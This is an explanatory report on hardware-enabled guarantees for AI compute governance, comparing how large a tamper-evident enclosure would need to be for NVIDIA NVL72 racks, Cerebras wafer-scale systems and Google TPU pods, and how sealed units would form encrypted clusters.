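# Tamper-Evident Boundaries for Wafer-Scale, Rack-Scale and Pod-Scale AI Computers

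## What a guarantee boundary is and why its size is in question

A guarantee boundary is the surface around the AI hardware that must be unaltered for a claim about that hardware to hold. The idea comes from proposals to verify how companies and governments use AI accelerators, which are processors specialised for AI arithmetic (graphics processing units, or GPUs, are the most common kind). These proposals put an accelerator in a protective housing with a small trusted processor that observes the accelerator's work, checks it against agreed rules and signs the result. Most describe a housing around a single chip or circuit board. But in the largest AI computers, dozens or thousands of accelerators, in one cabinet or many, compute together as one machine. It is unsettled how much of such a machine the housing should surround.

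### Proving how a machine has run

Governments might one day agree to limit the training of very large AI models. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of mechanisms such agreements could use, describes rules based on a compute threshold, the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. Each party would want evidence that the others were following the rules, but none would want foreign inspectors to read its code, its data or its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A trusted third party could inspect everything and report only whether each party had complied. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) think it extremely difficult to find a body that all the major powers would trust to do this, and propose using hardware instead.

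Cryptography alone could do some of this work in principle. For instance, a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the US think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), says that such proofs are still far too expensive for AI, and that there are many cheap ways to undermine monitoring that isn't anchored in hardware.

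So the evidence has to come from the machine, which belongs to the party under suspicion. Many chips already offer attestation, a signed statement from a device about its identity and the firmware or software it runs. The device uses a private key to sign a record of what it has loaded, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Confidential computing combines attestation with hardware features that isolate and encrypt a workload, so a remote party can check what is running without seeing the data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how two firms, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were extending this into a record of how a developer trained a model. Hardware keys sign the software the machine loads at the start and a session key, which signs any code and data the machine loads later.

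All of this assumes that the signing hardware is intact. Someone with physical access to the machine can replace the firmware and disturb the supply voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the firmware's signature. On a chip without defences against this attack, the replaced firmware passes the check, and the device may keep putting valid signatures on false statements. Petrie and Aarne noted that, as of April 2025, Nvidia did not claim that its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

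### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

Most of this literature builds on a proposal from August 2024, when a short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set two conditions. First, any workable way around the check, including sophisticated physical tampering, should permanently disable the device. Second, the authorities that set the rules should be able to change them without new hardware. The memo proposed a "secure processor" inside a securely assembled chassis. The concept came from David "davidad" Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Later that month, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) developed the memo's idea into a list of components in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, and a three-part report for ARIA followed in April 2025.

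The 2025 report renamed the secure processor the guarantee processor. It is a small general-purpose processor, ideally open-source so that rivals can audit it, that sits between the accelerator and the outside world or otherwise has access to what the accelerator does. It issues signed receipts. For example, three devices might report that they contributed X, Y and Z arithmetic operations to an intermediate result. Guarantee processors can add these up and sign a statement that the result took fewer than L operations in total, which is all the verifier learns.

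Guarantee processors must avoid counting the same operations twice when devices exchange results. Petrie and Aarne describe a device that performs 2,000 operations and passes its result to a second device, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back labelled 3,000. The first device would record 5,000 if it kept a single running total. Each guarantee processor instead keeps a separate count for every device that has contributed, and raises a count only when incoming data carries a higher figure, which gives the correct 3,000. An owner who could open the housing and reset one of these counters could make a forbidden training run look permissible.

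Negative claims require even more. To show that it has *not* trained an oversized model, a developer has to account for everything its chips did, leaving no spare capacity that could have been used for the forbidden run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) bases its whole framework on this kind of accounting. A boundary around a few compliant chips is therefore of little use, because every relevant accelerator has to be inside a boundary or covered by some other check.

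The secure enclosure is the physical barrier, with its seals or sensors, that keeps people away from the processor, the accelerator and the connections between them. It is probably harder to trust than the processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that formal methods can check a processor's logic after the fact, whereas the science of physical defences is much less established and a designer could more easily hide a weakness in them. They suggest that states that cannot agree on one design use several enclosures, one inside another, each from a different bloc.

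Dalrymple's original vision had no inspectors, no register of owners and no messages back to any authority, so the processor and the enclosure had to be close to flawless. By 2025 Petrie and colleagues, Dalrymple among them, had concluded that nobody could justify such trust in a technology before it had seen wide use, and that early versions would in practice need occasional physical inspections. Inspections affect how large the boundary can be. There is a strong case for making the enclosure small and very hard to breach if it must hold off a state unaided. With inspections, a weaker enclosure may be enough, and weaker enclosures are easier to build large.

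### Evidence of tampering and response to it

A tamper-evident enclosure is built so that interference leaves signs that inspection or measurement can reveal afterwards. Seals and continuous video are familiar examples, and both have long been used to monitor nuclear material. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects interference as it happens and reacts. Its sensors must work at all times, so it usually needs a battery for when mains power is off.

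The kind of claim determines which of the two a scheme needs. For a claim about the past, such as "these chips have run no training above the limit since January," evidence of tampering found afterwards is enough, because the verifier also decides afterwards. If the enclosure is intact when the inspector arrives, the verifier can rely on the signed record. If somebody has opened it, the verifier knows that the record is worthless from the last good inspection onwards. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues say such evidence is enough only if inspectors can reach the hardware and misuse does not have to be stopped at once.

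A promise about the future requires more than evidence of tampering. Suppose a state commits to running only approved workloads for five years, then in the third year cuts the enclosures open and trains whatever it likes. The broken seals would be evidence of the breach but would not stop it. For the promise to bind, the hardware must disable the accelerator before anyone can get at the guarantee processor, so that opening the enclosure destroys what the state wants. Petrie and Aarne list capacitors that discharge a destructive voltage into the chip, microscopic one-way fuses distributed through it, and, more experimentally, a reactive material on its surface that burns out critical parts. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the concept, Dalrymple (2025) said the device should "fail bricked".

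A milder response is to erase the device's secret keys. An opened accelerator can then no longer sign claims, and thieves cannot read the data it had encrypted. But the accelerator can still multiply matrices, so erasing keys protects the record and the data without enforcing a promise.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) falls between tamper evidence and tamper response. It is a circuit or structure whose manufacturing irregularities yield a secret key, and disturbing the structure destroys the key. Designers could embed a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall and derive a signing key from the mesh's electrical properties, so that drilling through the wall would destroy the key. This design needs no battery, and a remote verifier can notice the missing signature. Petrie and Aarne are cautious because deriving the key may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds.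 An attacker might also probe the wires that carry the key after the circuit reconstructs it. Finally, losing the key stops the accelerator from computing only if the accelerator depends on something encrypted under it, such as its firmware, and a single disloyal employee of the manufacturer could leak that firmware for every device at once.

Tamper evidence is the nearer prospect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of tamper-evident chips within one to five years as high, but notes that they only help detect violators, so enforcement has to come from elsewhere. It identifies the enclosure and the secure processor as the likely main difficulties in the full flexHEG design. Petrie and Aarne's own roadmap starts with a tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centres and leaves defence against an openly hostile state as a possible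 separate project.

### Covert and overt adversaries

The distinction between tamper evidence and tamper response corresponds to the distinction between covert and overt adversaries. A covert adversary is an owner who will cheat only if the chance of being caught is low, while an overt adversary does not care about being caught. Petrie and Aarne treat both companies under domestic regulation and states under a verification treaty as covert. They include states because once a state openly breaches the treaty, there is nothing left to verify. Overt adversaries become relevant when the hardware is meant to enforce a treaty after a party has abandoned it.

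The need for secrecy limits how many people can take part in an attack. Petrie and Aarne imagine a small group of trusted employees at a company (though they note that dozens took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud), perhaps hundreds of specialists in a secret state programme, and thousands of engineers working openly for a state that has renounced its commitments. Attackers also differ in how many devices they must compromise. A thief after one model's weights may need only one, while an owner who wants to run a large secret training job needs many, and each gives an inspector another chance to notice.

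The size of the enclosure affects how many break-ins are needed to evade the guarantee. If the owner of 720,000 GPUs wants 7,200 of them, or 1 per cent, free of the guarantee, the owner's staff must break into 7,200 enclosures when each holds one GPU, 1,800 when each holds a tray of four, and 100 when each holds a rack of 72. In all three cases the share of breached enclosures is the same, so an inspector who examines 300 at random and recognises every breach has roughly a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Moving from chip to rack therefore cuts the number of break-ins by a factor of 72 but barely changes the risk of detection, provided that signs of entry are as easy to find on a cabinet as on a chip package. Whether they are is a large part of the dispute. Petrie and Aarne observe that a larger surface has more room for flaws. Getting into a chip without leaving a trace requires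 rarer tools than getting into a cabinet.

### Physical and cryptographic boundaries

People often conflate two boundaries when they refer to "the security boundary". The physical boundary keeps out hands and tools. The cryptographic boundary encloses the devices that share keys and can therefore read and authenticate one another's data. The two need not coincide, and much of the argument about size depends on how much they can differ.

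Petrie and Aarne's procedure for forming an encrypted cluster shows how a cryptographic boundary can differ from a physical enclosure. The operator first declares which devices may send data to which. Each guarantee processor obtains the public keys of its permitted partners, either from an outside governance service that approves the request or from a table stored locally. It then generates a random session key and sends it to those partners, encrypted so that only they can recover it. From then on, it uses this key to encrypt data leaving its enclosure, and the partners can decrypt the data and detect any alteration. Two enclosures at opposite ends of a building can therefore lie within one cryptographic boundary, even if technicians work in the corridor between them. One locked cabinet can also hold machines in separate cryptographic boundaries, such as those of two customers who share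 no keys.

If the traffic on a cable between two accelerators is encrypted and authenticated, someone who taps or splices the cable cannot read the data or insert false data unnoticed, so the cable can stay outside any enclosure. If the traffic is unencrypted, the cable has to be inside one. Small enclosures therefore need encryption on every link that crosses their walls, while large enclosures can contain more of the links and let them run unencrypted.

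Encrypted systems still need a physical boundary, because every device that holds keys needs protection from tampering. This includes any network switch that does arithmetic on the data passing through it, since the switch has to decrypt that data first. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, a single compromised device also exposes the session keys of every device that sends to it, and an attacker could use those keys to read or forge those devices' traffic. Petrie and Aarne suggest occasional additional signatures as a partial remedy against forgery.

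### The open choice of size

Petrie and colleagues put one AI chip in each enclosure by default, with several chips under one guarantee processor as the alternative. But in the technical part of the report, Petrie and Aarne write that the enclosure could hold a single chip, one accelerator's circuit board, several accelerators in a tray (a removable drawer in a rack), many accelerators in a rack, or something larger. Their extreme example is an entire data centre. The interim report had called data-centre security an "extreme extension" of a large enclosure and left it out of scope.

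They do not choose among these, and the considerations they give favor different sizes. A large enclosure is probably quicker to design and deploy, since it does not have to fit tightly around one particular accelerator. But the more accelerators it holds, the likelier it is that one of them fails, and for security nobody should open the enclosure once it is closed. The uncertainties they single out for further investigation include how often accelerators need maintenance and how far operators could reduce it, and the choice of size depends in good part on that rate.

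There are three proposals for how large the boundary should be. The first is to seal each chip or tray and encrypt the links between them. The second is to seal a whole rack or a whole wafer-scale system, which is a computer built around one processor the size of a dinner plate. The third is to secure a pod (a group of racks on a dedicated network that work as one machine) or an entire data hall with guards, sensors and inspections instead of a sealed box. The proposals differ in how often someone would have to open the enclosure, how technicians could make repairs without losing the guarantee, and where the guarantee processor would sit.

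## What would be enclosed in a wafer-scale system, an NVL72 rack and a TPU pod

How much of a machine a tamper-evident boundary would enclose depends on the machine's design. Three machines cover most of the range. NVIDIA's NVL72 is a single rack of 72 GPUs. Cerebras, an American chip company, makes wafer-scale systems. Google joins thousands of its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), into pods.

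An enclosure around any of these systems needs openings for electricity, coolant, data and the management links that operators use to start machines and find faults. Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure to be cheap, fit common server layouts and existing interconnects, and work with both air and liquid cooling. As a rough guide, they think extra cost becomes a significant burden at 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent where regulation requires the hardware and 20 per cent where senior leaders back it.

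The openings for data are the hardest to plan for. Large AI computers have a scale-up network, whose fast links make many accelerators behave as one machine, and a slower scale-out network, which joins these machines to one another and to storage. The more data crosses an enclosure's wall, the more the machine has to encrypt and the faster a guarantee processor at the wall has to work. One useful measure of an enclosure is therefore the ratio of the bandwidth inside it (how much data its internal links can carry per second) to the bandwidth leaving it.

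### The NVL72 rack

The GB300 NVL72, which uses NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips, has 18 compute trays and nine switch trays. According to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, each compute tray holds four GPUs and two CPUs, for a total of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in the rack, and each switch tray holds two switch chips. The switches belong to NVLink, the company's scale-up network. Every GPU has 18 NVLink connections, one to each of the 18 switch chips, so any GPU can reach any other through a single switch. These 1,296 connections carry about 130 terabytes per second (TB/s) in total. NVIDIA explains in its account of the next generation that the rack looks like one large accelerator to software.

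The connections run through a copper backplane at the rear. In Lenovo's version, the backplane consists of four cartridges of copper cable, each in its own protective frame. The switch trays have no NVLink ports on the front, and NVLink does not extend from one rack to the next. A wall around the whole rack would therefore contain all NVLink traffic.

If a wall enclosed a single GB300 compute tray, all 7.2 TB/s of the tray's NVLink bandwidth would cross it. All 18 of a GPU's NVLink connections go to switch chips in other trays, so even two GPUs in the same tray exchange data through the backplane. Only the links between the tray's CPUs and GPUs, and the traffic to its memory and drives, would stay inside.

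Sealing only the compute trays would also leave the switch trays exposed, and these process data as well as forwarding it. In the next generation, the switches add up results from several GPUs as the data passes through, at up to 14.4 trillion operations per second in each tray. Such switches hold keys, so they need enclosures too. Each rack would then have 27 tray-sized enclosures, and each of the 1,296 connections would leave one and enter another.

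That next generation, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is now in full production with the same number of GPUs and CPUs. NVIDIA originally announced 260 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth for the rack, or 3.6 TB/s per GPU, but its current specification is 216 TB/s, or 3 TB/s per GPU. Many comparisons still use the older figures.

While the rack is working on a model, the weights are mostly in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside each GPU. A Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of HBM, plus up to 54 TB of slower memory attached to the CPUs. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1 TB if each parameter occupies one byte, so even a very large model fits easily inside the rack wall. But developers load the weights from storage outside the rack, and during training they regularly save copies back to it. NVIDIA also sells a separate storage system that lets many machines share the working state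 of long conversations, and a companion rack of Groq chips that helps generate a model's output. An operator who uses either one routinely sends a model's intermediate data through the wall.

Power enters through six or eight shelves, which convert it to direct current at about 50 volts and feed a metal bar running down the rear of the rack. NVIDIA puts the GB300 rack's requirement at up to 142 kilowatts (kW), while Lenovo gives 135 kW with peaks of 155 kW. For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA publishes a whole-site figure of 40,000 GPUs in 100 megawatts. That is about 180 kW per 72 GPUs, but it includes their share of the site's other power use, so the rack itself presumably draws less.

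Nearly all of this power turns into heat. In Lenovo's GB300 rack, liquid removes about 90 per cent of it and air removes the rest. The liquid flows through a supply pipe and a return pipe at the rear, with a quick-release coupling at each tray. Air cools the drives, optical modules and power distribution boards, and eight fans in each compute tray keep it moving. At 135 kW, the air has to remove about 13.5 kW, so a sealed GB300 rack would need vents or an internal radiator. NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin compute tray is fully liquid-cooled, which should make it easier to enclose.

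Each GB300 compute tray has four 800-gigabit-per-second sockets for the scale-out network. It also has a BlueField card, a network adapter with its own processor, which has two ports for storage and outside traffic. Across the rack that makes 72 sockets and 36 ports. With two coolant pipes, a feed for each power shelf and a handful of management cables, a rack-sized enclosure would have about 120 openings. The enclosure could cover connectors that operators would rarely need in normal use, such as the display socket and two USB ports, one of them for debugging, on Lenovo's compute tray. Two small switches inside the rack already gather the management connections, so the only management cables that would have to leave the enclosure are the ones from those switches.

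The Vera Rubin rack has 32.4 TB/s of external bandwidth, counting both directions. This is consistent with the parts list, where each GPU accounts for 0.4 TB/s on the scale-out network and 0.05 TB/s as its share of the tray's BlueField card. The ratio of internal to external bandwidth is about 6.7 to 1 (216 to 32.4 TB/s). For the GB300 rack, the same method gives 16.2 TB/s of external bandwidth and a ratio of 8 to 1. Enclosing the rack would therefore remove the need to encrypt most of the traffic, but one or more guarantee processors at the wall would still have to handle tens of terabytes per second.

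Technicians can replace many parts of the rack separately, including power supplies, drives and network adapters. The smallest part containing a GPU that they would normally swap on site is the compute tray, which weighs 29 kilograms in Lenovo's version. Lenovo advises customers who want quick repairs to keep whole spare trays on hand.

### The wafer-scale system

Chipmakers normally print many copies of a chip on a silicon wafer and then cut them apart, but Cerebras leaves them joined. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) describes the company's third-generation processor, the WSE-3, as a grid of 84 identical blocks with wiring across the strips where a saw would normally cut. The processor is a square about 21.5 centimetres on a side, with 900,000 small cores and 44 gigabytes (GB) of memory spread among them. This memory is SRAM, which is very fast and which other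 processors have in much smaller amounts.

The smallest possible enclosure for a wafer already surrounds what would be dozens of chips in another machine. Nobody could tap the links between them without cutting into the silicon. The practical minimum is somewhat larger, since the wafer cannot work without the assembly around it. In Cerebras's CS-3, introduced in 2024, this assembly is the "engine block", a stack of a copper cold plate, the wafer, a flexible connector and a circuit board, pressed together. The connector has to be flexible because silicon and circuit board expand at different rates, and the mismatch across a part this wide could crack a conventional package. Eighty-four power converters on the other side of the board supply the wafer with about 25 kW.

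The engine block sits in a chassis about 70 centimetres high, with power supplies, pumps and the electronics that convert the wafer's signals to ordinary Ethernet. The chassis has 12 Ethernet connections at 100 gigabits per second each. The coolant needs larger openings. Xie and colleagues put the flow at about 100 litres a minute, nearly three times as much per kilowatt as the reference design for NVIDIA's racks. The water has to arrive at about 21°C, whereas an NVL72 accepts water at 45°C.

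In August 2026 Cerebras introduced the CS-4, a full rack with three wafers. The wafers have the same design as before but run at twice the clock speed. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) gives the rack's power as 125 to 135 kW, about the same as an NVL72. Each wafer has its own "backpack", a self-contained unit that plugs into the rear of the rack. Cerebras (2026) lists its contents as power conversion, liquid cooling, network connections and control electronics, all built around the wafer.

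The Cerebras backpack is probably the easiest part of any of the three machines to enclose, because most of the components that might need servicing are already outside it. *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (Cerebras, 2026) describes a front section of the rack that holds the air-cooled power supplies, up to 30 for each backpack, and passes direct current at 54.5 volts to the rear. Coolant reaches the backpack through couplings that technicians can disconnect without draining the system, and optical fibres run through protected conduits, out of the way of anyone working on the rack. A wall around the backpack would therefore need openings for low-voltage power, coolant, fibre and a management link. Operators can upgrade the network modules in the field, but these modules are part of the backpack, so a designer would have to decide whether to put them inside the wall.

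A wall around the whole CS-4 would need openings for up to six power feeds from above, a coolant supply and return, and the fibres. The three wafers together have 7.2 terabits per second of external bandwidth, which 18 ports at 400 gigabits per second could carry. With that many ports, the rack would need fewer than 30 openings apart from its management links, about a quarter as many as an NVL72. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) explains that operators can connect backpacks directly in a chain, with no switch. Links between wafers in the same rack would then stay inside the wall.

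Each CS-4 wafer has about 178,000 times as much internal bandwidth as external bandwidth. Cerebras (2026) lists 53.5 petabytes per second (53,500 TB/s) inside the wafer and 2.4 terabits per second (0.3 TB/s) to the outside. The ratio was the same in the CS-3, because doubling the clock speed for the CS-4 doubled both figures.

This number is not comparable with the NVL72's ratio. Xie and colleagues point out that links on a wafer differ from links between separate packages, although Cerebras has compared the two in claiming that one wafer has more than 200 times the scale-up bandwidth of a whole Rubin rack. The wafer's total is the sum of very many small links between neighbouring cores, about 59 GB/s for each core, and a message that crosses the wafer uses many of them in turn. NVLink's total counts only bandwidth into and out of the GPUs, not within them.

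The external figure is easier to interpret and matters more for an enclosure. A CS-4 wafer's 2.4 terabits per second is only about a third more than the 1.8 terabits per second that a single Rubin GPU can send out of its rack. A guarantee processor at the wafer's wall would therefore have far less traffic to handle than one at the wall of an NVL72. Cerebras can manage with so little external bandwidth because it puts different layers of a large model on different wafers. The heavy traffic within a layer stays on one wafer, and mostly the layer's output has to travel to the next.

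### Weight streaming

Narrow external links and small memory weaken the guarantee. The wafer's 44 GB of memory holds about 22 billion parameters at two bytes each, and the largest models have more than a trillion. When customers train models too large for the wafer, Cerebras stores the weights off the wafer.

The method, weight streaming, keeps all of the model's weights in a separate memory system called MemoryX. The wafer works on one layer at a time, so only a single layer has to fit on it. Cerebras' *Weight Streaming Execution* explains that MemoryX sends the first layer's weights to the wafer, which applies them to the training data, and the next layer's weights follow. Training then runs through the layers in reverse to work out how each weight should change, and those changes have to return to MemoryX because it holds the lasting copy of the weights. A network called SwarmX connects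 MemoryX to the wafers and combines results when several of them train one model together. When Cerebras announced the design for an earlier generation, it said that a single wafer-scale system could have up to 2.4 petabytes of MemoryX storage, enough for a model of 120 trillion parameters.

So an enclosure around the wafer's chassis would leave the model outside. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), part of a US national laboratory, for example, has one wafer-scale system, a CS-2, and around it a cluster of conventional servers for MemoryX, SwarmX, management and preparing input data. Anyone with access to those servers could copy the weights or replace them between training steps. Copying is a normal part of operation, since Cerebras' *Weight Streaming and Pipelined Execution* describes downloading all the weights from MemoryX at intervals to save the state of a training run.

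How much this matters depends on what the owner wants to prove. A sealed chassis may be enough to show that the wafer performed no more than a certain number of operations, because the vast majority of the arithmetic takes place on the wafer. Proving which model the wafer trained, or that the weights have not been copied, requires more. The guarantee processor could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights as they enter and of the changes as they leave, which would tie the work to a particular model but would not keep the weights secret. Keeping them secret would require a separate enclosure for MemoryX and an encrypted link between it and the wafer. The traffic is heavy but manageable. A trillion-parameter model occupies 2 TB at two bytes per parameter and would take about 13 seconds to send once at the CS-3's full external bandwidth.

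Cerebras does the opposite when customers run a finished model. When it announced a service for Meta's Llama 4 models, Cerebras said the service answers quickly because all of a model's parameters stay in the chip's memory. The weights are then inside the enclosure, but a large model needs many enclosures. Xie and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, needs about 20 wafers to handle its longest inputs and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. Twenty wafers fill nearly seven CS-4 racks, so a wall around one rack would enclose only a fraction of the model.

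Intermediate results from conversations in progress also stay outside, in a separate server with 6 TB of memory that comes with each CS-3. Cerebras designed the CS-4 to work alongside other companies' accelerators, which read the user's prompt and pass the resulting state to the wafers. In that arrangement, part of the computation for every answer happens on hardware that a Cerebras enclosure would not cover.

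### The TPU pod

Google's eighth generation of TPUs comes in two versions, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for running finished models. An 8t pod has 9,600 chips and 2 petabytes of HBM, according to StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*. That is about 208 GB per chip. During training, the weights are spread across this memory. Google-designed Axion CPUs are the hosts that feed the chips data and instructions.

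The chips of an 8t pod form a three-dimensional torus, a block in which each chip has direct links to six neighbours: left and right, front and back, above and below. A chip on one face of the block links to the corresponding chip on the opposite face. Because of these wrap-around links, the longest route covers half of each dimension, which in a block of 8 by 8 by 16 chips is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps. Data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between rather than through a central switch of the kind an NVL72 has, so any chip may be carrying traffic unrelated to its own work.

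Google has built its large training pods out of cubes since the fourth generation of TPUs. A rack holds 64 chips, four to a board, wired with copper into a 4 by 4 by 4 cube. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 chips, so 96 links leave the cube and run over optical fibre to a set of optical circuit switches. The switches use tiny movable mirrors to direct light from one fibre into another, which connects a face of one cube to a face of the next. If an 8t pod keeps this arrangement, its 9,600 chips make up 150 cubes, with 14,400 optical links between the racks and the switches.

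The mirrors let Google divide a pod into slices, groups of chips that each work as a separate machine. ServeTheHome reported from Google's presentation at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that operators can create slices of any size or shape, and the switches also let them replace a failed part of a slice with a spare. A slice might use racks at opposite ends of the hall in the morning and different racks in the afternoon. No physical wall can follow these changes, so a boundary around a slice has to be cryptographic. A physical boundary has to surround either the individual racks (or something smaller) or everything the mirrors can connect.

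One advantage of optical switches over NVIDIA's is that they redirect light without reading the data it carries, so encrypted traffic passes through unchanged and the switches don't need the keys. But whoever controls the switches' mirrors decides which chips can work together. To check a claim about the size of a training cluster, a verifier therefore needs either evidence of how the switches were set or signed records from the chips showing which other chips they exchanged data with.

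A wall around one rack encloses a smaller share of the traffic in a TPU pod than in an NVL72, where it contains all of the scale-up traffic. The 64 chips of a TPU cube have 384 link ends in total, and 96 of them lead outside the cube, so a quarter of the scale-up traffic would still need encryption. The ratio of inside to outside link ends is 3 to 1 on the scale-up network alone, and it is lower once the scale-out network is included.

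The TPU 8i has a different layout, which Google calls Boardfly. NAND Research describes groups of eight four-chip boards, fully connected by copper cables, with optical switches joining 36 such groups into a pod of 1,152 chips. Data takes at most seven hops between any two chips. An enclosure could be divided in much the same way, with the 32-chip copper-connected group as the natural small unit and fibre between the units.

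Two further networks lead out of an 8t pod, according to Google Cloud. Virgo, a scale-out network, links more than 134,000 chips, or about 14 pods, and Jupiter connects the racks to storage and other services. Virgo can carry 47 petabits per second between the two halves of the system. That works out at 0.35 terabits per second for each chip in each direction, or roughly 840 TB/s in and out of a pod combined. An enclosure around the pod's 150 racks would in effect be a building. At 800 gigabits per second per link, it would have about 4,200 openings for Virgo alone, besides those for power and coolant.

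The pod's internal bandwidth can only be estimated from the previous generation, Ironwood, whose chips each had about 1.2 TB/s for links to their neighbours. If the 8t is at least as fast, a pod has 11,500 TB/s or more inside, and the ratio is about 14 to 1. The ratio would be half as large if Virgo's 47 petabits cover traffic in one direction only, and larger if the 8t's links are faster than Ironwood's. As a rough guide to power, an Ironwood pod of 9,216 chips drew nearly 10 megawatts, as much as about 70 GB300 racks.

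The table counts external bandwidth in both directions for the NVIDIA and Google machines but in only one for Cerebras, as is the convention for Ethernet. Counting both directions would halve the Cerebras ratio.

| Machine | Accelerators per unit | Bandwidth inside | Bandwidth leaving | Ratio | Power | Smallest replaceable part with an accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 GPUs | 130 TB/s | 16.2 TB/s | 8 to 1 | 135–142 kW, peaks of 155 kW | Compute tray (4 GPUs) |
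| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 GPUs | 216 TB/s | 32.4 TB/s | 6.7 to 1 | Up to about 180 kW, including a share of the site | Compute tray (4 GPUs) |
| Cerebras CS-4 rack | 3 wafers | 160,500 TB/s, within the separate wafers | 0.9 TB/s | 178,000 to 1 | 125–135 kW | Backpack (1 wafer) |
| TPU 8t pod | 9,600 TPUs | About 11,500 TB/s at Ironwood's link speed | About 840 TB/s, without Jupiter | About 14 to 1 | Roughly 10 MW, judging by Ironwood | Probably a board (4 TPUs) |

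## The case for sealing each chip or tray and encrypting the links

The smallest practical boundary surrounds one accelerator or one tray, and encryption protects the data that passes between sealed units. Petrie and colleagues take this approach by default, with one chip in each enclosure. Its advantages are mostly practical, since technicians can still replace one part at a time and chipmakers are already building link encryption into their products.

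### Small enclosures and simple repairs

Makers of security hardware have decades of experience in protecting cryptographic coprocessors, small processors that store keys and sign with them. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale, made by IBM and Private Machines, that had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for such equipment. No publicly known attack had broken any of the four, though one had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably get into the best enclosures available today.

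The clearest advantage of small enclosures is easier repair. When a sealed tray fails, a technician can replace it without opening either tray, and the rest of the rack keeps running. The replacement would have to prove its identity before it joined the other trays. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack, technicians can already replace compute and switch trays while the rack is running, and NVLink reroutes traffic when a switch goes offline. The new compute trays also have no internal cables, hoses or fans, so operators may have fewer reasons to open them.

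A smaller enclosure is also less likely to contain a failed part. For illustration, if each GPU had a 5 per cent chance of failing within a year, independently of the others, a tray of four would have about a 19 per cent chance of containing a failure, and a rack of 72 would have about a 98 per cent chance.

The smallest enclosures, however, are hard to build. A single NVIDIA B200, a Blackwell-generation GPU, gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. If the enclosure wall runs between the chip and its cold plate, the wall has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the wall surrounds both, either the coolant has to pass through it or a closed loop inside has to transfer its heat to a second loop outside.

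Chip-level protection would also take years to arrive. Petrie and Aarne guess that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all the leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so unprotected hardware might stay in frontier use for 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers started. An enclosure that fits around an existing tray could come sooner.

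### Forming an encrypted cluster

A job on three GPUs, A, B and C, illustrates Petrie and Aarne's procedure for joining sealed units into one machine. GPU A sends data to B and C, and B sends data to C.

The operator first declares these three connections as a directed graph in which every device has a unique identifier. Each guarantee processor then reads the graph and lists the devices that its GPU will send to. A's list contains B and C, B's list contains only C, and C's list is empty.

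Next, each guarantee processor gets the public keys of the devices on its list, either from a table stored on the device or from an outside governance system. The governance system returns the keys with a signed approval that can include limits on bandwidth or time.

A's processor generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts A's outgoing data. It encrypts one copy of the key with B's public key and another with C's, then sends them the copies. B and C decrypt the key with their private keys, check A's approval if the rules require it, and load the key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data. B then generates its own session key and shares it with C in the same way. C can now read data from both A and B, B can read data from A, and unlisted devices can read none of it.

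The procedure uses slow public-key cryptography only to hand over the session keys. It protects the data with AES-GCM, a fast standard method that encrypts each message and attaches a tag that exposes any alteration. Most of the computation in AES-GCM doesn't depend on the data, so a circuit can do it in advance and add almost no delay when the data arrives. However, the sender must give every message a number it has never used before with that key, because a single repetition could let an attacker work out the key.

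The choice between a governance system and a local table matters politically. With a governance system, an authority learns the layout of every cluster before the job starts and can refuse to approve one above an agreed size. A governance system can also reduce the amount of public-key cryptography, which could become a burden when very many devices all need to reach one another. A local table gives the owner more privacy, but somebody has to compile it, and one false entry could admit an unsealed device to the cluster. The manufacturer would normally supply the table. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the manufacturing publish its own table, so that outsiders can check that the tables match.

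### Switches and compromised devices

NVIDIA's NVLink switches do arithmetic on the data passing through them, so they need their own keys and enclosures. If one GPU sends a 3 and another sends a 4, the switch can return 7 to both and save them a round of messages. It cannot do this with numbers encrypted under AES, because the sum of two ciphertexts does not decrypt to the sum of the original numbers. Petrie and Aarne therefore treat such a switch as a full member of the cluster, with its own guarantee processor.

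An operator could avoid sealing the switches by turning off their arithmetic, but the system would lose some speed. NVIDIA says that adding results inside the switches cuts the traffic for this type of exchange by up to half and makes one common way of dividing a model among GPUs up to 20 per cent faster. To keep the feature in a Vera Rubin rack with chip-sized enclosures, the operator would have to seal 36 switch chips as well as 72 GPUs.

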